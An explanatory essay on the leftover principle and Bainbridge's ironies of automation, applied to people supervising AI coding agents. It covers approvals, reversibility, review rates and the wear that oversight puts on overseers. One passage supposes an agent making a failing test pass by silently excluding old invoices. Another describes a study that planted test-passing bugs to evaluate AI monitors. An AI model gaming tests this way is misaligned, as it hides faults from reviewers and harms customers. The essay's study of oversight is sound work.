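# The Leftover Principle and the Ironies of Automation When AI Agents Take the Easy Steps

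## What is the leftover principle?

The leftover principle is the rule of automating everything a machine can do and giving people whatever work remains. Designers of factories, aircraft and power stations have often followed it without naming it. It now also shapes much office work, because AI systems can do many of the steps in a programmer's or an accountant's day.

In a small software job, for example, a programmer asks an AI agent to add a feature that lets customers download all their past invoices as a single file. The agent reads the company's code, drafts the change, tests it and submits it for review. Along the way it stops twice for permission, once to install an outside software library and once to read the live customer database, and the programmer approves both. One test keeps failing through several attempted repairs. The programmer eventually works out that it fails because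 invoices from before 2019 store their dates in another format, for reasons nobody wrote down. So the programmer wrote a request, approved two actions and diagnosed one failure, and the agent did the rest.

An AI agent here is an AI system that uses tools to carry out several steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. A step is the smallest unit of work that someone could give to either a person or an agent, such as running the tests or approving the database access. The request, the two approvals and the diagnosis are leftover steps, which the programmer keeps because no agent does them.

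Engineers use the term "function allocation" for deciding which parts of a job people do and which parts machines do. In *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025), who work at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, say the need for it depends on whether the whole system must run automatically, for instance for safety, and whether it can. The answer is seldom yes to both, so designers usually have to divide the work, and the leftover principle is one way to do that.

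### Where the idea came from

Research on function allocation began with air traffic control. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) advised the American board planning the country's future air traffic system, and set out in eleven statements what people and machines each do better. These statements became the Fitts list. They judged people better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, keeping large amounts of information for years and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. They judged machines better at responding fast and applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, calculating and deducing, and doing many things at once.

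The psychologists offered the comparison only as a starting point and wrote that nobody could foresee what machines engineers might build. They also reached a conclusion that is hard to reconcile with the leftover principle. They argued that people become bored and inattentive when they have little to do except watch a machine, so in general machines should monitor people, and the tasks that people keep should be active and interesting in themselves.

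Later engineers mostly remembered the list. Read literally, it means that a designer should automate whatever machines do better and leave the other functions to people. The psychologist Nehemiah Jordan attacked that reading in 1963, and de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, retrace the dispute. Jordan accepted every fact in the list but rejected the comparison between people and machines. To make that comparison, Jordan argued, a designer has to describe the person's work in a machine's terms, and an engineer can generally use such a description to build a machine that does the work better. The comparison therefore leads designers to remove people from the system. Jordan thought people and machines were complementary, because people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are consistent but inflexible. The engineer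 Thomas Sheridan, quoted by Inagaki (2003) in *Adaptive Automation*, later concluded that designers should throw out the idea of comparing people with machines but keep the facts about what each does best.

Fitts had seen the same difficulty. In 1962 he wrote that if psychologists understood how a person performs a function, they could presumably build a device to do it as well or better, so the lack of such a device showed only their ignorance. He called his attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

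De Winter and Dodou think the paradox is a fallacy, because the 1951 list credited people with abilities that nobody could describe mechanically, above all inductive reasoning. That argument is weaker now. They themselves acknowledged that machine learning had brought a form of inductive reasoning to computers, and Dickerson and colleagues now describe AI as matching or beating people at some tasks that once seemed uniquely human. Each such advance removes an entry from the human side of the list. If designers keep following the list, a rule that began with human strengths becomes the leftover principle, under which people get whatever machines cannot do yet.

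Alphonse Chapanis, who wrote the 1951 report with nine others, put the principle more bluntly, saying that it was reasonable to mechanise everything that can be mechanised. But he attached a condition that the bare version of the principle omits, which is that specialists in human performance must make sure the remaining tasks are within human capabilities. *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control* (Merat and Louw, 2020) takes this condition from a 1970 paper by Chapanis.

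Robert Bailey's textbook *Human Performance Engineering* (1982) later named the practice leftover allocation. By 1991 it appeared in the standard classifications. One by William Rouse, reported by Inagaki, lists it beside comparison allocation (the method of the Fitts list) and economic allocation, under which a person keeps a job that a machine could do if the person is cheaper.

### Three principles, one software change

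In *Joint Cognitive Systems* (2005), Erik Hollnagel and David Woods instead sort the approaches into the leftover, compensatory and complementarity principles. Each principle divides the invoice job differently.

Under the leftover principle, the programmer writes the request because the agent cannot know what the company wants, approves the two actions because the company has withheld those permissions from the agent, and makes the diagnosis because the agent tried and failed. None of these reasons has to do with the programmer. Nobody asked whether a person who had written none of the code was well placed to find a problem with old dates. Hollnagel and Woods expect two kinds of leftovers: small chores that are not worth the cost of automating, and tasks too complex, rare or irregular for designers to specify. The date problem is of the second kind. The approvals fit neither kind very well,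 since software could easily click "approve" and they are left to the programmer because the company does not trust the agent with them.

The compensatory principle gives each step to whichever party does it better, as the Fitts list does. This could move work in either direction. The programmer, who knows the company's history, might choose which odd invoices the tests should cover, even though the agent can choose some itself. An automated scanner might take over the decision about the software library if it catches more malicious code than a busy programmer does. But it is hard to know who is better. According to Inagaki, Sheridan complained that such comparisons need data from the particular setting, and that these data mostly do not exist. An advantage can also change during the day, because people tire and do worse under time pressure. With AI agents, the comparison goes out of date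 whenever a new model comes out.

Complementarity starts from how well the person and the machine perform together, including when something goes wrong. A designer working this way might have the programmer and the agent plan the change together, have the agent list its assumptions about the data, and leave the programmer to write the part that handles dates. When the test failed, the programmer would have been working on that code an hour earlier. On an ordinary day, when nothing fails, the job would probably take longer.

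De Winter and Dodou fairly object that theories of complementarity widen a designer's view but give no explicit answer about whether to automate a given function, and are hard to prove wrong. Two designers could divide the invoice job in quite different ways and both claim to be following complementarity. The Fitts list does give an explicit answer, and it describes well the common practice of giving machines the routine work and leaving diagnosis and planning to people. But De Winter and Dodou defend it as a theory that explains allocations designers have already made, and say that its purpose is not to guide new ones.

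### The assumption underneath

Designers who follow the leftover principle consider each step separately and automate it if a machine can do it. This makes sense only if automating one step leaves the others unchanged.

In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) call this assumption the substitution principle, the belief that a new device has only its intended effects on a system. They trace it to the idea of interchangeable parts, which they say also underlies the Fitts list. They argue that swapping parts works when the parts do not interact and do not wear appreciably. When parts do interact, changing one alters what the others have to do.

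The steps of the invoice job do interact. When the programmer also did the coding, the request could be a line on a sticky note, because its reader already knew what it meant. The agent needs a more detailed request. The two approvals are new steps, added because an agent was doing the work and somebody had to decide what it could access or change. A programmer writing the change by hand would quite likely have come across the old date format while reading the invoice code, well before any test failed. Now the same person starts the diagnosis knowing less, even though it looks like the only unchanged step on a chart of the workflow.

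In earlier work that de Winter and Dodou cite, Dekker makes the general point that using a computer's strength does not simply make up for a human weakness, because it creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often unanticipated ones. De Winter and Dodou answer that the Fitts list never treated machines as simple substitutes for people, since human abilities are so central to it. That seems right as a reading of the 1951 report, but it does little to defend the leftover principle, which has no list of human abilities.

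Some steps are nearly independent, though. If the agent formats the code, or runs tests that the programmer would have started by pressing a button, the rest of the job hardly changes. So the assumption is sometimes true. Before giving a step to the agent, a designer could check the assumption by asking which other steps depend on what a person learns by doing that one. The leftover principle includes no such check. Bainbridge (1983) based much of her criticism of automation on the tasks that this approach leaves to operators.

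### Why designers use it anyway

The leftover principle is easy to apply. A designer only has to find out whether a machine can do the step, and a trial will often settle that in an afternoon. The compensatory principle requires measuring people and machines in the same setting, and complementarity requires studying how the work gets done. The leftover principle also requires no theory of human work, which is an advantage in a field where theories conflict.

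It also uses machines fully, so nobody pays a person to do what software already does well. And it never goes out of date, because a step moves to an agent as soon as the agent can do it, whereas engineers have been revising the Fitts list since the 1950s. Much of the work that moves is work few people want back. Merat and Louw note that designers have historically given machines work that was monotonous, repetitive or unsafe.

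The principle requires people to cope with whatever is left over. Hollnagel and Woods think this is a cavalier view of people because it treats them as endlessly flexible machines. Still, people are flexible and often do cope, as the programmer did by finding the date format. Hollnagel and Woods would accept mechanising everything that can be mechanised where the automation is certain to work every time and never suddenly needs a person, but they doubt that many such cases exist.

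Merat and Louw describe partly automated driving as an example of the leftover approach, in which drivers get the tasks that the machine cannot do yet and turn from controllers into monitors. The car steers and keeps its distance from the vehicle in front. The driver watches the road and the car, and takes over when the automation reaches a situation it cannot handle. Engineers automated steering and distance-keeping because they could, which left drivers with the kind of monitoring task that Fitts and colleagues had warned against giving to people.

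Merat and Louw describe a simulator experiment in which they and colleagues made the automation fail without warning. On one trip, each driver read words off message signs along the road, which kept attention on the road ahead. On the other, the driver also did a visual search task on a screen near the gear shift. With the extra task, drivers took longer to regain control and strayed out of their lane more often. Both trips were automated, so the experiment measures the effect of dividing a monitor's attention and doesn't show how the same people would have done had they been driving all along. But designers should expect distracted monitors, because freedom to do something else is much of what makes an automated car attractive. For such safety-critical work, *To automate or not to automate* (2023) describes the opposite policy of holding the technology back until it can take over the whole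 task.

Driving is a hard case for the principle because the person has to take over at once. Merat and Louw point out that on a factory floor the user can start and stop a task, and that a slow transfer from machine to person does no harm. The invoice job is closer to factory work, because the programmer can spend an hour reading the agent's code before trying to fix the failed test.

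## What did Bainbridge argue, and does it hold for AI agents?

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automating an industrial process can add to the problems with its human operator, even though the designer hoped to get rid of them. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances that produces the direct opposite of what one would expect.

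Bainbridge wrote mostly about operators in the control rooms of process plants, though she also took examples from aircraft cockpits. A computer ran the process in normal conditions, and the operator was there to take over when conditions became abnormal.

### The argument of 1983

Bainbridge starts with designers who consider operators unreliable and inefficient and so try to eliminate them. She points out that designers also make mistakes, which can be a major source of trouble once the plant is running. A designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves the operator the tasks that the designer cannot think how to automate. This is the leftover principle, although she does not use the name. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of tasks, and the designer may have given little thought to how to support the operator in doing them.

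These tasks are monitoring the automatic system and, if it goes wrong, either calling someone more experienced or taking over. Taking over requires three things that people get from running the process themselves.

Bainbridge argued that the finer parts of manual skill, such as how far to move a control and when, fade without use. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level quickly and smoothly with few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent a long time monitoring may have become a beginner again, and will also find it hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own misjudged correction. They take over when something has already gone wrong, which is when an operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

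Operators also need to know how the process behaves, because they have to invent responses to faults they have never seen. They can retrieve this knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they develop it only through practice with feedback on whether their ideas worked. Classroom teaching without that practice leaves them with facts they hardly understand and soon forget.

Finally, they need an up-to-date picture of the process. Operators who controlled a plant by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. The picture they built up included predictions about what would happen next and decisions about what they would do, as well as readings. Someone who has to step in suddenly has no such picture, and must either act on very little information or take time to look around. Researchers later studied this as part of the out-of-the-loop problem,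 in which people who have been watching a process instead of running it understand it less well and take over more slowly.

Bainbridge thought that people could not do the monitoring well either. Vigilance experiments had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can replace the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Operators at some plants had to keep a written log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

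A more basic difficulty is that the company installed the computer because it controls the process better than the operator does, and then asked the operator to check it. Bainbridge called this checking "an impossible task". If the computer's decisions follow fully specified rules, it makes them faster and with more variables than a person can, so nobody can verify in real time that it is following the rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable overall. If the company bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator also has no good basis for overruling it.

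Bainbridge also reported some concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of monitors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills. Her "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. Operators get plenty of experience of thinking about the process in their normal work when alarms are frequent, but they need separate training to get it when alarms are rare.

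### Her evidence, and how the claims fared

Bainbridge supported some of these claims with studies, citing the vigilance experiments and several comparisons of experienced and inexperienced process operators. But she cited no study in which monitoring had made experienced operators perform like inexperienced ones. For the claim about retrieving knowledge, she asked readers to think of a school subject they had once passed an exam in and not thought about since. She said that people who had collected figures on designers' errors were reluctant to publish them.

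Some of the other evidence was thin or mixed. A study linking control systems to operators' stress and health was preliminary. Another, which Bainbridge knew from a conference talk, found that computer assistance made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. In cockpit research, people controlled a single variable better by hand, but in a full simulator, where they had more to do, they did better with an autopilot. So Bainbridge argues mostly from what psychologists knew about skill, memory and attention. She gives good reasons to expect certain failures but doesn't estimate how often they happen.

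*Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (Strauch, 2018) compares Bainbridge's predictions with accident reports. Barry Strauch had worked for the US National Transportation Safety Board and took part in several of the investigations. An accident on a cruise ship very closely matches Bainbridge's account of what happens when operators take over from automation. The captain and his deputy gave the automatic navigation system a wrong value for the state of the sea, and the ship began to wander. They raised the steering limit to silence the alarms, then handed over to the second mate and left the bridge. The mate did not know about the settings, so he could not tell what was causing the turns. As the turns grew, he switched off the automation and steered by hand, as operators learn to do in unfamiliar situations, but his corrections made the ship swing further each time.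 It heeled 24 degrees, injuring 298 people.

Experience with earlier accidents did not always prevent similar ones. In accidents in 1984, 2009 and 2013, airline pilots failed to notice that their speed was wrong because they believed the automatic throttle was controlling it.

Strauch concludes that the ironies are still unresolved, but he also reports that accidents have become rarer. In 1983 the United States commonly had two or three major airline accidents a year. When he was writing, the country's most recent fatal jet crash had been in 2013. He credits much of this improvement to more reliable equipment and to better procedures, oversight and training. Since he picked accidents that illustrate Bainbridge's paper, his review shows that the failures she described do happen. It can't show that automation made flying more dangerous, because accident reports leave out the flights on which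 automation prevented a mistake. Aviation seems to have become safer without solving her problem, but it did so with simulators, compulsory flight tests and professional investigators, and few offices that use AI agents have anything similar.

### Time to think and ways to undo

Her argument carries over least well where time matters. Bainbridge said the right solution depends on how quickly a process changes and how simple and cheap it is to shut down. If shutdown is simple and cheap, the system can do it automatically. The hard cases are processes like an aircraft in flight, which somebody has to stabilise. She concluded that people "can be impressive problem solvers" without time pressure but are less effective under it.

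Much agent work, like the invoice job, is on the easy side of this line. To take over, the programmer only had to read and edit text, which takes no fine sense of timing. The programmer lacked a picture of the current state but could rebuild it, because the code and the failed test were still there an hour later, whereas the process in a plant would have moved on.

Often the person does not take over at all. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use software agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers rarely watched an agent while it ran and mostly reviewed the result afterwards. When a run went wrong, some found it unreliable to correct the agent midway, so they would stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again, which a plant operator cannot do with a reactor. But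 reviewing afterwards can leave developers with code they don't understand. One spent quite a bit of time on a change as small as a font size, because they had to work out how the agent's code fitted together.

Undoing an agent's work is harder than restarting it. Developers can always roll back an agent's working memory, as *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out, but only some of its changes to the world. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have a full record of that state, whoever is responsible must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen the change or acted on it. The invoice feature meets these conditions until customers start using it. If the agent had emailed real invoices to the wrong customers during a test, restoring a backup would not have undone the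 mistake.

Waghmare and Sufi also classified 536 tools that agents can use. They judged that 333 leave nothing to undo, and they put 115 of the other 203 in the class that is hardest to reverse. These labels are drafts made with the help of AI. Sufi later reviewed a sample with AI suggestions. Of the 148 ratings from that review, 75 matched the draft, 67 were in a less reversible class, and six were in a more reversible one.

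A list of tools doesn't show how often agents use each one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers nearly a million actions by agents running on the company's models, and only 0.8% of them appeared irreversible. The company's model Claude classified the actions, and privacy rules kept staff from inspecting the underlying data. Almost half the actions were in software engineering, where keeping old versions is routine. If the figure is about right, 100 average actions would include roughly one irreversible one, though such actions surely cluster in certain kinds of job.

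Mistakes get harder to undo over time because other people build on them. Waghmare and Sufi ran tests in which an agent edited a file and a second writer then added to it. Restoring the saved copy removed both the agent's edit and the second writer's work. Merging software could keep the later work if the two had changed separate paragraphs, but it could not resolve overlapping edits. Many agents lack even these tools. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory from one task to the next, describes rollback as their rarest capability, and rarer still for outside effects such as payments.

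So extra time helps only if somebody notices the error, and it doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis. In 2010 an oil pipeline burst in Michigan and set off alarms in the control room almost at once. Strauch recounts that the operators attributed the alarms to a harmless gap in the flow of oil and believed this for more than 17 hours. They restarted the pumps twice, which pushed more oil out through the break. When they asked their supervisors for help, the supervisors agreed with them. The operators had far more time than a pilot gets, but they used it to act on the wrong explanation.

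Productivity demands can also create time pressure. In *AI and the ironies of automation*, on his blog, Friedrichsen considers how each point in the 1983 paper applies to AI agents. He grants that office work seldom requires anyone to act within seconds. But he expects companies to want "superhuman" productivity, which would require the human checker to understand the output at the same speed, and he thinks stressed people lose much of their capacity for careful analysis. He has no measurements of this, but it seems plausible. An important difference from a reactor emergency is that managers create this pressure and could remove it.

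### Checking what an agent has done

Bainbridge's premises about monitoring hold up better for AI agents. A plant operator can at least compare a temperature with its target value. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long texts and code often have no single correct answer to check against.

The computer in the "impossible task" followed fully specified rules, so a human checker had little to add. But nobody fully specified the invoice feature, and the programmer may know better than the agent what the company wants from it. Trying out a finished program is also usually quicker than writing one. The programmer's advantages shrink as agents improve, though. If an agent does a task better than its reviewer, their disagreement is weak evidence that the agent is wrong, and the reviewer again has trouble knowing which decisions to accept.

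Agents' errors can also be hard to see. Bainbridge warned that an automatic controller may hide a fault by compensating for it until the situation is beyond control, and she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Strauch describes a Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine over the Pacific. The autopilot steered harder and harder against the uneven thrust until it reached its limit and disengaged, and the aircraft went into a spiralling dive. The pilots regained control only shortly before it would have hit the sea.

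An agent could hide a fault in a similar way. Suppose the invoice agent had made the failing test pass by leaving out every invoice from before 2019. The programmer would have seen every test pass and had no reason to look further, and might not have learned of the fault until a customer complained.

In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) planted errors of this type to test AI systems that monitor agents' work. They altered software in 500 places so that it no longer did what its documentation described, and kept only alterations that the existing tests missed. In one example, a program that should score answers by exact match scores them by similarity in meaning, which changes what the score measures. Because the researchers made the errors themselves, the exercise doesn't measure how often agents make them. It does prove that code can pass its tests and still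 be wrong, yet some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Other users are more worried. Of 21 experienced users of coding agents surveyed in *Hedwig* (2026), 13 named subtle bugs that get through review as a leading concern, more than named any other.

The vigilance research applies less well to agents. It studied people watching a display on which hardly anything happens, whereas a person checking an agent usually has too much to read. Friedrichsen describes plans of a hundred lines or more that always sound confident and are nearly always fine, but occasionally contain a serious mistake deep inside. The developers in the interviews added that they had to reread the code after every fix because the agent might have changed something elsewhere. In both situations, errors are rare and the checker's attention drifts.

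Bainbridge argued that a person can follow a computer's decisions in detail only if the computer uses methods the person understands and works at a pace the person can keep up with, even if that is less efficient. For AI agents, this would mean giving up some of the speed that companies buy them for.

Public software projects give some idea of how much of agents' work goes unread. Developers submit changes as pull requests, which other people can review before the project accepts them. According to *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026), 79% of agents' pull requests in one large dataset and 49% in another were accepted without any comment or review from anyone else. After adjusting for factors such as the size of the change and the project's popularity, the odds of a human review were 64% lower for agents' changes than for people's. Of the roughly 13,000 agent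 pull requests with a recorded review in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 59% were reviewed only by other agents.

These figures probably overstate the neglect, since people can read a change without leaving a comment. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agent changes accepted without review fell steadily over the period it covers. Among projects that skip some reviews, 69% of agents' changes to tests went in unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. People seem to be reviewing mainly the changes they consider risky. That is sensible as long as they can recognise a risky change without reading it, but the invoice agent's imaginary shortcut would have looked like a routine repair.

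### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues go further than Bainbridge. In an August 2026 position paper, they argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising agents weakens the abilities a supervisor needs. Agents ask for permission so often that users stop paying close attention to what they approve, much as Bainbridge's operators wrote down numbers without noticing them. The agents also do the work that would have maintained the users' skills and judgement.

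They add a danger Bainbridge did not consider. Developers often train AI systems on users' reactions. If a tired user approves a plan without reading it properly, the approval may count as a success, and training will then favour confident plans that are easy to skim, which users will scrutinise even less. The three call this a potential feedback loop, but do not say that anyone has observed all of it.

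Their evidence for the slogan itself is indirect. They cite programmers' accounts of flagging attention, research on critical thinking among people who use AI, and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. Most of this research concerns people who let AI do their work, and very little follows people who supervised agents over months. It therefore doesn't separate the effect of supervising from the effect of no longer doing the work. If people lose skills because they stop doing the work, they would lose them even without supervising anything.

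One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for anyone to adapt. Data from Anthropic partly support the objection. New users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They appear to have switched from approving every step to intervening when something looks wrong. That is a form of adaptation, though the data do not measure whether they intervene at the right moments.

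Others object that better explanations and records of agents' actions will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but they argue that explanations can be wrong, that people seldom study them closely, and that no interface can make up for an exhausted or unqualified reviewer. The invoice job gives their argument some support. A perfect record would have shown the programmer what the agent tried, but not why old invoices had a different date format.

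The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people want. They reply that nobody has demonstrated this, that regulations require oversight now, and that training on the preferences of worn-down users would reproduce the problem. They add that developers increasingly train AI on feedback from other AI, which they say further weakens human correction. But this would also weaken the feedback loop they describe, because worn-down users' approvals would matter less to training.

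It is too early to test what Bainbridge said about later generations because, as Friedrichsen observes, the people now supervising agents learned their jobs by doing the work, and most have used agents only for a short time. An early sign of the conditions for her final irony comes from Anthropic, where Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Each intervention had been a chance to think about the work. If agents keep improving, supervisors will have fewer such chances, and the problems that still reach them will tend to be stranger. But the irony applies only if somebody still has to step in, and a company might reasonably decide that nobody has to where mistakes do little harm.

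### People as components

Hollnagel and Dekker apply the idea of an irony to human factors, the field Bainbridge was contributing to, which studies how people work with machines. They object that the field treats people as components that engineers can specify, train and fit into a system, and so treats variation in how people work as a defect. They think most systems keep running because of this variation, since designers never fully foresee the conditions of the work. They cite a study of anaesthetists who received new equipment for monitoring patients during heart surgery. Its standard displays did not suit the work, so the staff went through an elaborate procedure to rearrange them before each operation and came to call the result the "normal" screen.

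They also argue that software which accepts only certain responses makes its user behave like a machine. An agent's request for permission can have this effect. The programmer in the invoice job could approve or refuse the outside library. Unless the agent also accepted typed replies, a programmer who thought the library was safe but unnecessary could not have said so.

The criticism applies only partly to Bainbridge. Much of her paper is about what operators need to be a dependable backup, which does treat them rather like equipment in need of maintenance. But she also found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. Forty years later, Hollnagel and Dekker describe the same contradiction when they write that designers imagine a worker who is obedient most of the time and creative when necessary. The programmer had to be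 both in one afternoon, clicking "approve" twice and then working out a piece of company history that nobody had recorded.

They support their case with examples but do not measure how often variation helps or causes errors. They accept that variation needs limits. They advise finding out how people actually do the work before redesigning it. Among other questions, they ask workers to name the stupidest thing the company asks them to do to get a tool to work.

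## Which steps do AI agents leave to people?

A step can stay with a person because it is hard to automate, would cost too much to automate, or is something agents have been forbidden to do. None of these reasons means the step is hard for people. In the invoice job, approving the software library took one click, while diagnosing the failed test took patience and some knowledge of the company's history.

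Different tasks are hard for machines and for people. In *Expertise*, a study of how automation changes occupations, Autor and Thompson (2025) point out that almost any adult can box light items or greet customers without training, although the abilities involved are still at the limit of what engineers can automate. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) describe the opposite case in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. In 2025 an AI system from Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which very few people could do, yet in figures from 2026 robots managed only 12% of real household tasks. So knowing that agents don't do a step isn't enough to tell how hard it is, and it helps more to know why they don't do it.

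### Six kinds of leftover step

The leftover steps of office work fall roughly into six kinds, though a single step can belong to more than one.

| What the person does | Why no agent does it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| States what is wanted | The agent has no other way of knowing | A traveller explains what an expense was for |
| Grants permission | The company does not let the agent decide | A programmer approves access to the live customer database |
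| Checks the output | Nobody trusts the agent's own checks enough | A reviewer reads new code before the project accepts it |
| Supplies access or physical action | The agent cannot reach the system or the object | A clerk counts the boxes on a shelf |
| Handles a rare failure | Designers did not foresee it, or it happens too seldom to be worth automating | A programmer traces a failed test to an old date format |
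| Judges where no test exists | Nobody can score the answer, or not soon enough | A manager chooses which feature to build next |

Autor and Thompson note that most professionals file their own expense claims, since only the traveller knows why they spent the money. Filing them needs no skill, but it is hard to hand over completely.

Stating the requirements can take more work in software. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in the summer of 2025 described drafting plans with an agent before it started, and splitting a task into small pieces they could test separately. One gave the example of a traveller who goes from X to Y and takes a break at T. An agent given only that outline may write T into the route, when good software would have a setting for how long the stop lasts. Another developer had to keep specifying that the code should be in Python, which seemed obvious.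 A third compared writing a prompt to composing a coherent story in 15 seconds. When planning made no progress, one developer would go back to doing part of the agent's step, writing the central piece of code by hand and giving it to the agent as a guide, because that was the clearest way to explain what they wanted.

People can also grant or refuse permission in advance. One of the developers kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while another used the default settings and had hardly looked into changing them. A standing rule replaces many separate approvals, but whoever writes it has to foresee what might go wrong.

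How much developers check depends on what the code is for. One developer read and approved every line, because colleagues' decisions about the wider system would rely on somebody knowing exactly how the code worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes meant only for demonstrations. Several judged the result largely by the agent's plan, assuming the agent had followed it. Some trusted the agent when they were working with something unfamiliar. One of them released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month before, after reviewing every line and thinking it looked fine. This would appear on a workflow chart as a completed human check, even though the developer admitted to being no judge of Go.

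The steps left to people because an agent lacks access or can't act physically are often easy and dull. Someone copies an error log out of a system that the agent can't open, or calls a supplier who can only be reached by phone. Whether a person keeps such a step depends a good deal on cost. A company could connect its agent to an old payroll system, but if anyone needs a figure from it only twice a year, having a person look it up is cheaper.

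When people say that AI will free them for more interesting work, they usually mean making judgements that can't be readily tested. For example, a manager who chooses a product's next feature won't know this week, and may never know, whether customers would have preferred a different one. This makes it hard to train an agent to choose well and to tell whether the manager does.

### When rare steps arrive together

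Many rare failures can happen at the same moment, which an average failure rate doesn't show. Waymo's driverless taxis handle nearly all of the driving but can request help from remote staff. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and the company says they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from staff before moving. The power cut produced so many of these requests at once that staff fell behind, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

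Each of these requests was probably easy, since a person can see at a glance that a traffic light is out, but there were too many of them. Human drivers each used their own judgement at the dark lights, whereas cars running the same software in the same city all meet the same unfamiliar condition together. A company that sets its staffing by the average number of requests per day will have too few people when this happens.

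The same could happen in an office. Suppose a bank changes the layout of its statements, and every agent that reconciles accounts with that bank stops and asks for help the same morning. A clerk who usually gets three questions a day might get three hundred, most with the same answer. A good designer would let the clerk answer them all at once, which is fine as long as the questions really are the same.

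### What software engineers report

Software engineers were among the first to hand over much of their work to AI. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 158 professional engineers in October 2024 and 101 in April 2025; 95 answered both times. All of them used AI coding assistants, most commonly GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT. They rated whether the tools made them spend more or less time designing, writing code, refactoring (tidying existing code), reviewing, testing and debugging.

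By the second survey, 82% of respondents reported spending less time writing code and 2% reported spending more. Reviewing code was the only activity that averaged above "about the same", and it was only slightly above. Among the engineers who answered both surveys, none of the six activities changed significantly on its own over the six months, but the balance shifted significantly toward reviewing, testing and debugging. Vella and Blincoe measured this shift by subtracting the average rating for the other three activities from the average for these three. The difference grew from 0.26 to 0.53 on the five-point scale.

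Checking rose less than one might expect, given how much less code the engineers were writing. Vella and Blincoe suspect that the survey's categories missed some of the checking. An engineer who glances at a suggestion and rejects it is checking, but may not think of that as code review. They propose a category based on the written answers, called supervisory engineering work, which consists of directing the AI, evaluating what it produces and correcting it. Directing doesn't fit any of the six activities, because it happens before there is anything to review.

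The ratings are impressions, and engineers can be badly wrong about their own time. Vella and Blincoe cite a randomised trial in which developers took 19% longer with AI tools but estimated that they had been 20% faster. The survey also left out anyone who had tried the tools and given up. However, recorded behaviour offers some support for the ratings. Vella and Blincoe also cite an analysis of open-source projects in which core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and produced 19% less of their own after Copilot arrived.

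The larger problem is that the survey ended in April 2025, when an assistant typically suggested code to an engineer who was still writing the program. Today's agents can work for hours without an engineer. The trend has probably continued, but we can't learn much from the survey's proportions about how engineers spend their day now.

Vella and Blincoe also observe that an engineer with an AI assistant decides with every prompt which tasks to keep, whereas the designer of a power station decides once for the operator. This complicates the leftover principle. Earlier research they cite found that developers were most willing to hand over writing tests and documentation, which they enjoyed least, and least willing to hand over building new features, which they enjoyed most. To that extent, people keep steps because they like them, though engineers under pressure to use agents for everything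 have less freedom to do so.

The leftover steps sometimes go to someone other than the person who used the AI. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, analysed 1,154 posts from discussions on Reddit and Hacker News in which developers complained about low-quality AI output. A recurring complaint was that developers saved time by generating code, and their colleagues then spent that time reviewing it. One team of six reviewers was receiving 30 pull requests a day. Another reviewer felt like the first person ever to look at the code. Some wrote that developers passed their review comments straight back to the AI, so the reviewers were in effect writing its next prompt. Baltes and colleagues found these discussions by searching for the phrase "AI slop", so the posts can't show how common the experience is, but they do show how a tool can save its user's time while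 adding to the total amount of human work.

Some teams responded by moving the checking back to the author. They required authors to review their own changes before asking anyone else to, or refused to look at pull requests of more than 500 lines. These rules assign a leftover step to a particular person, which the leftover principle does not do.

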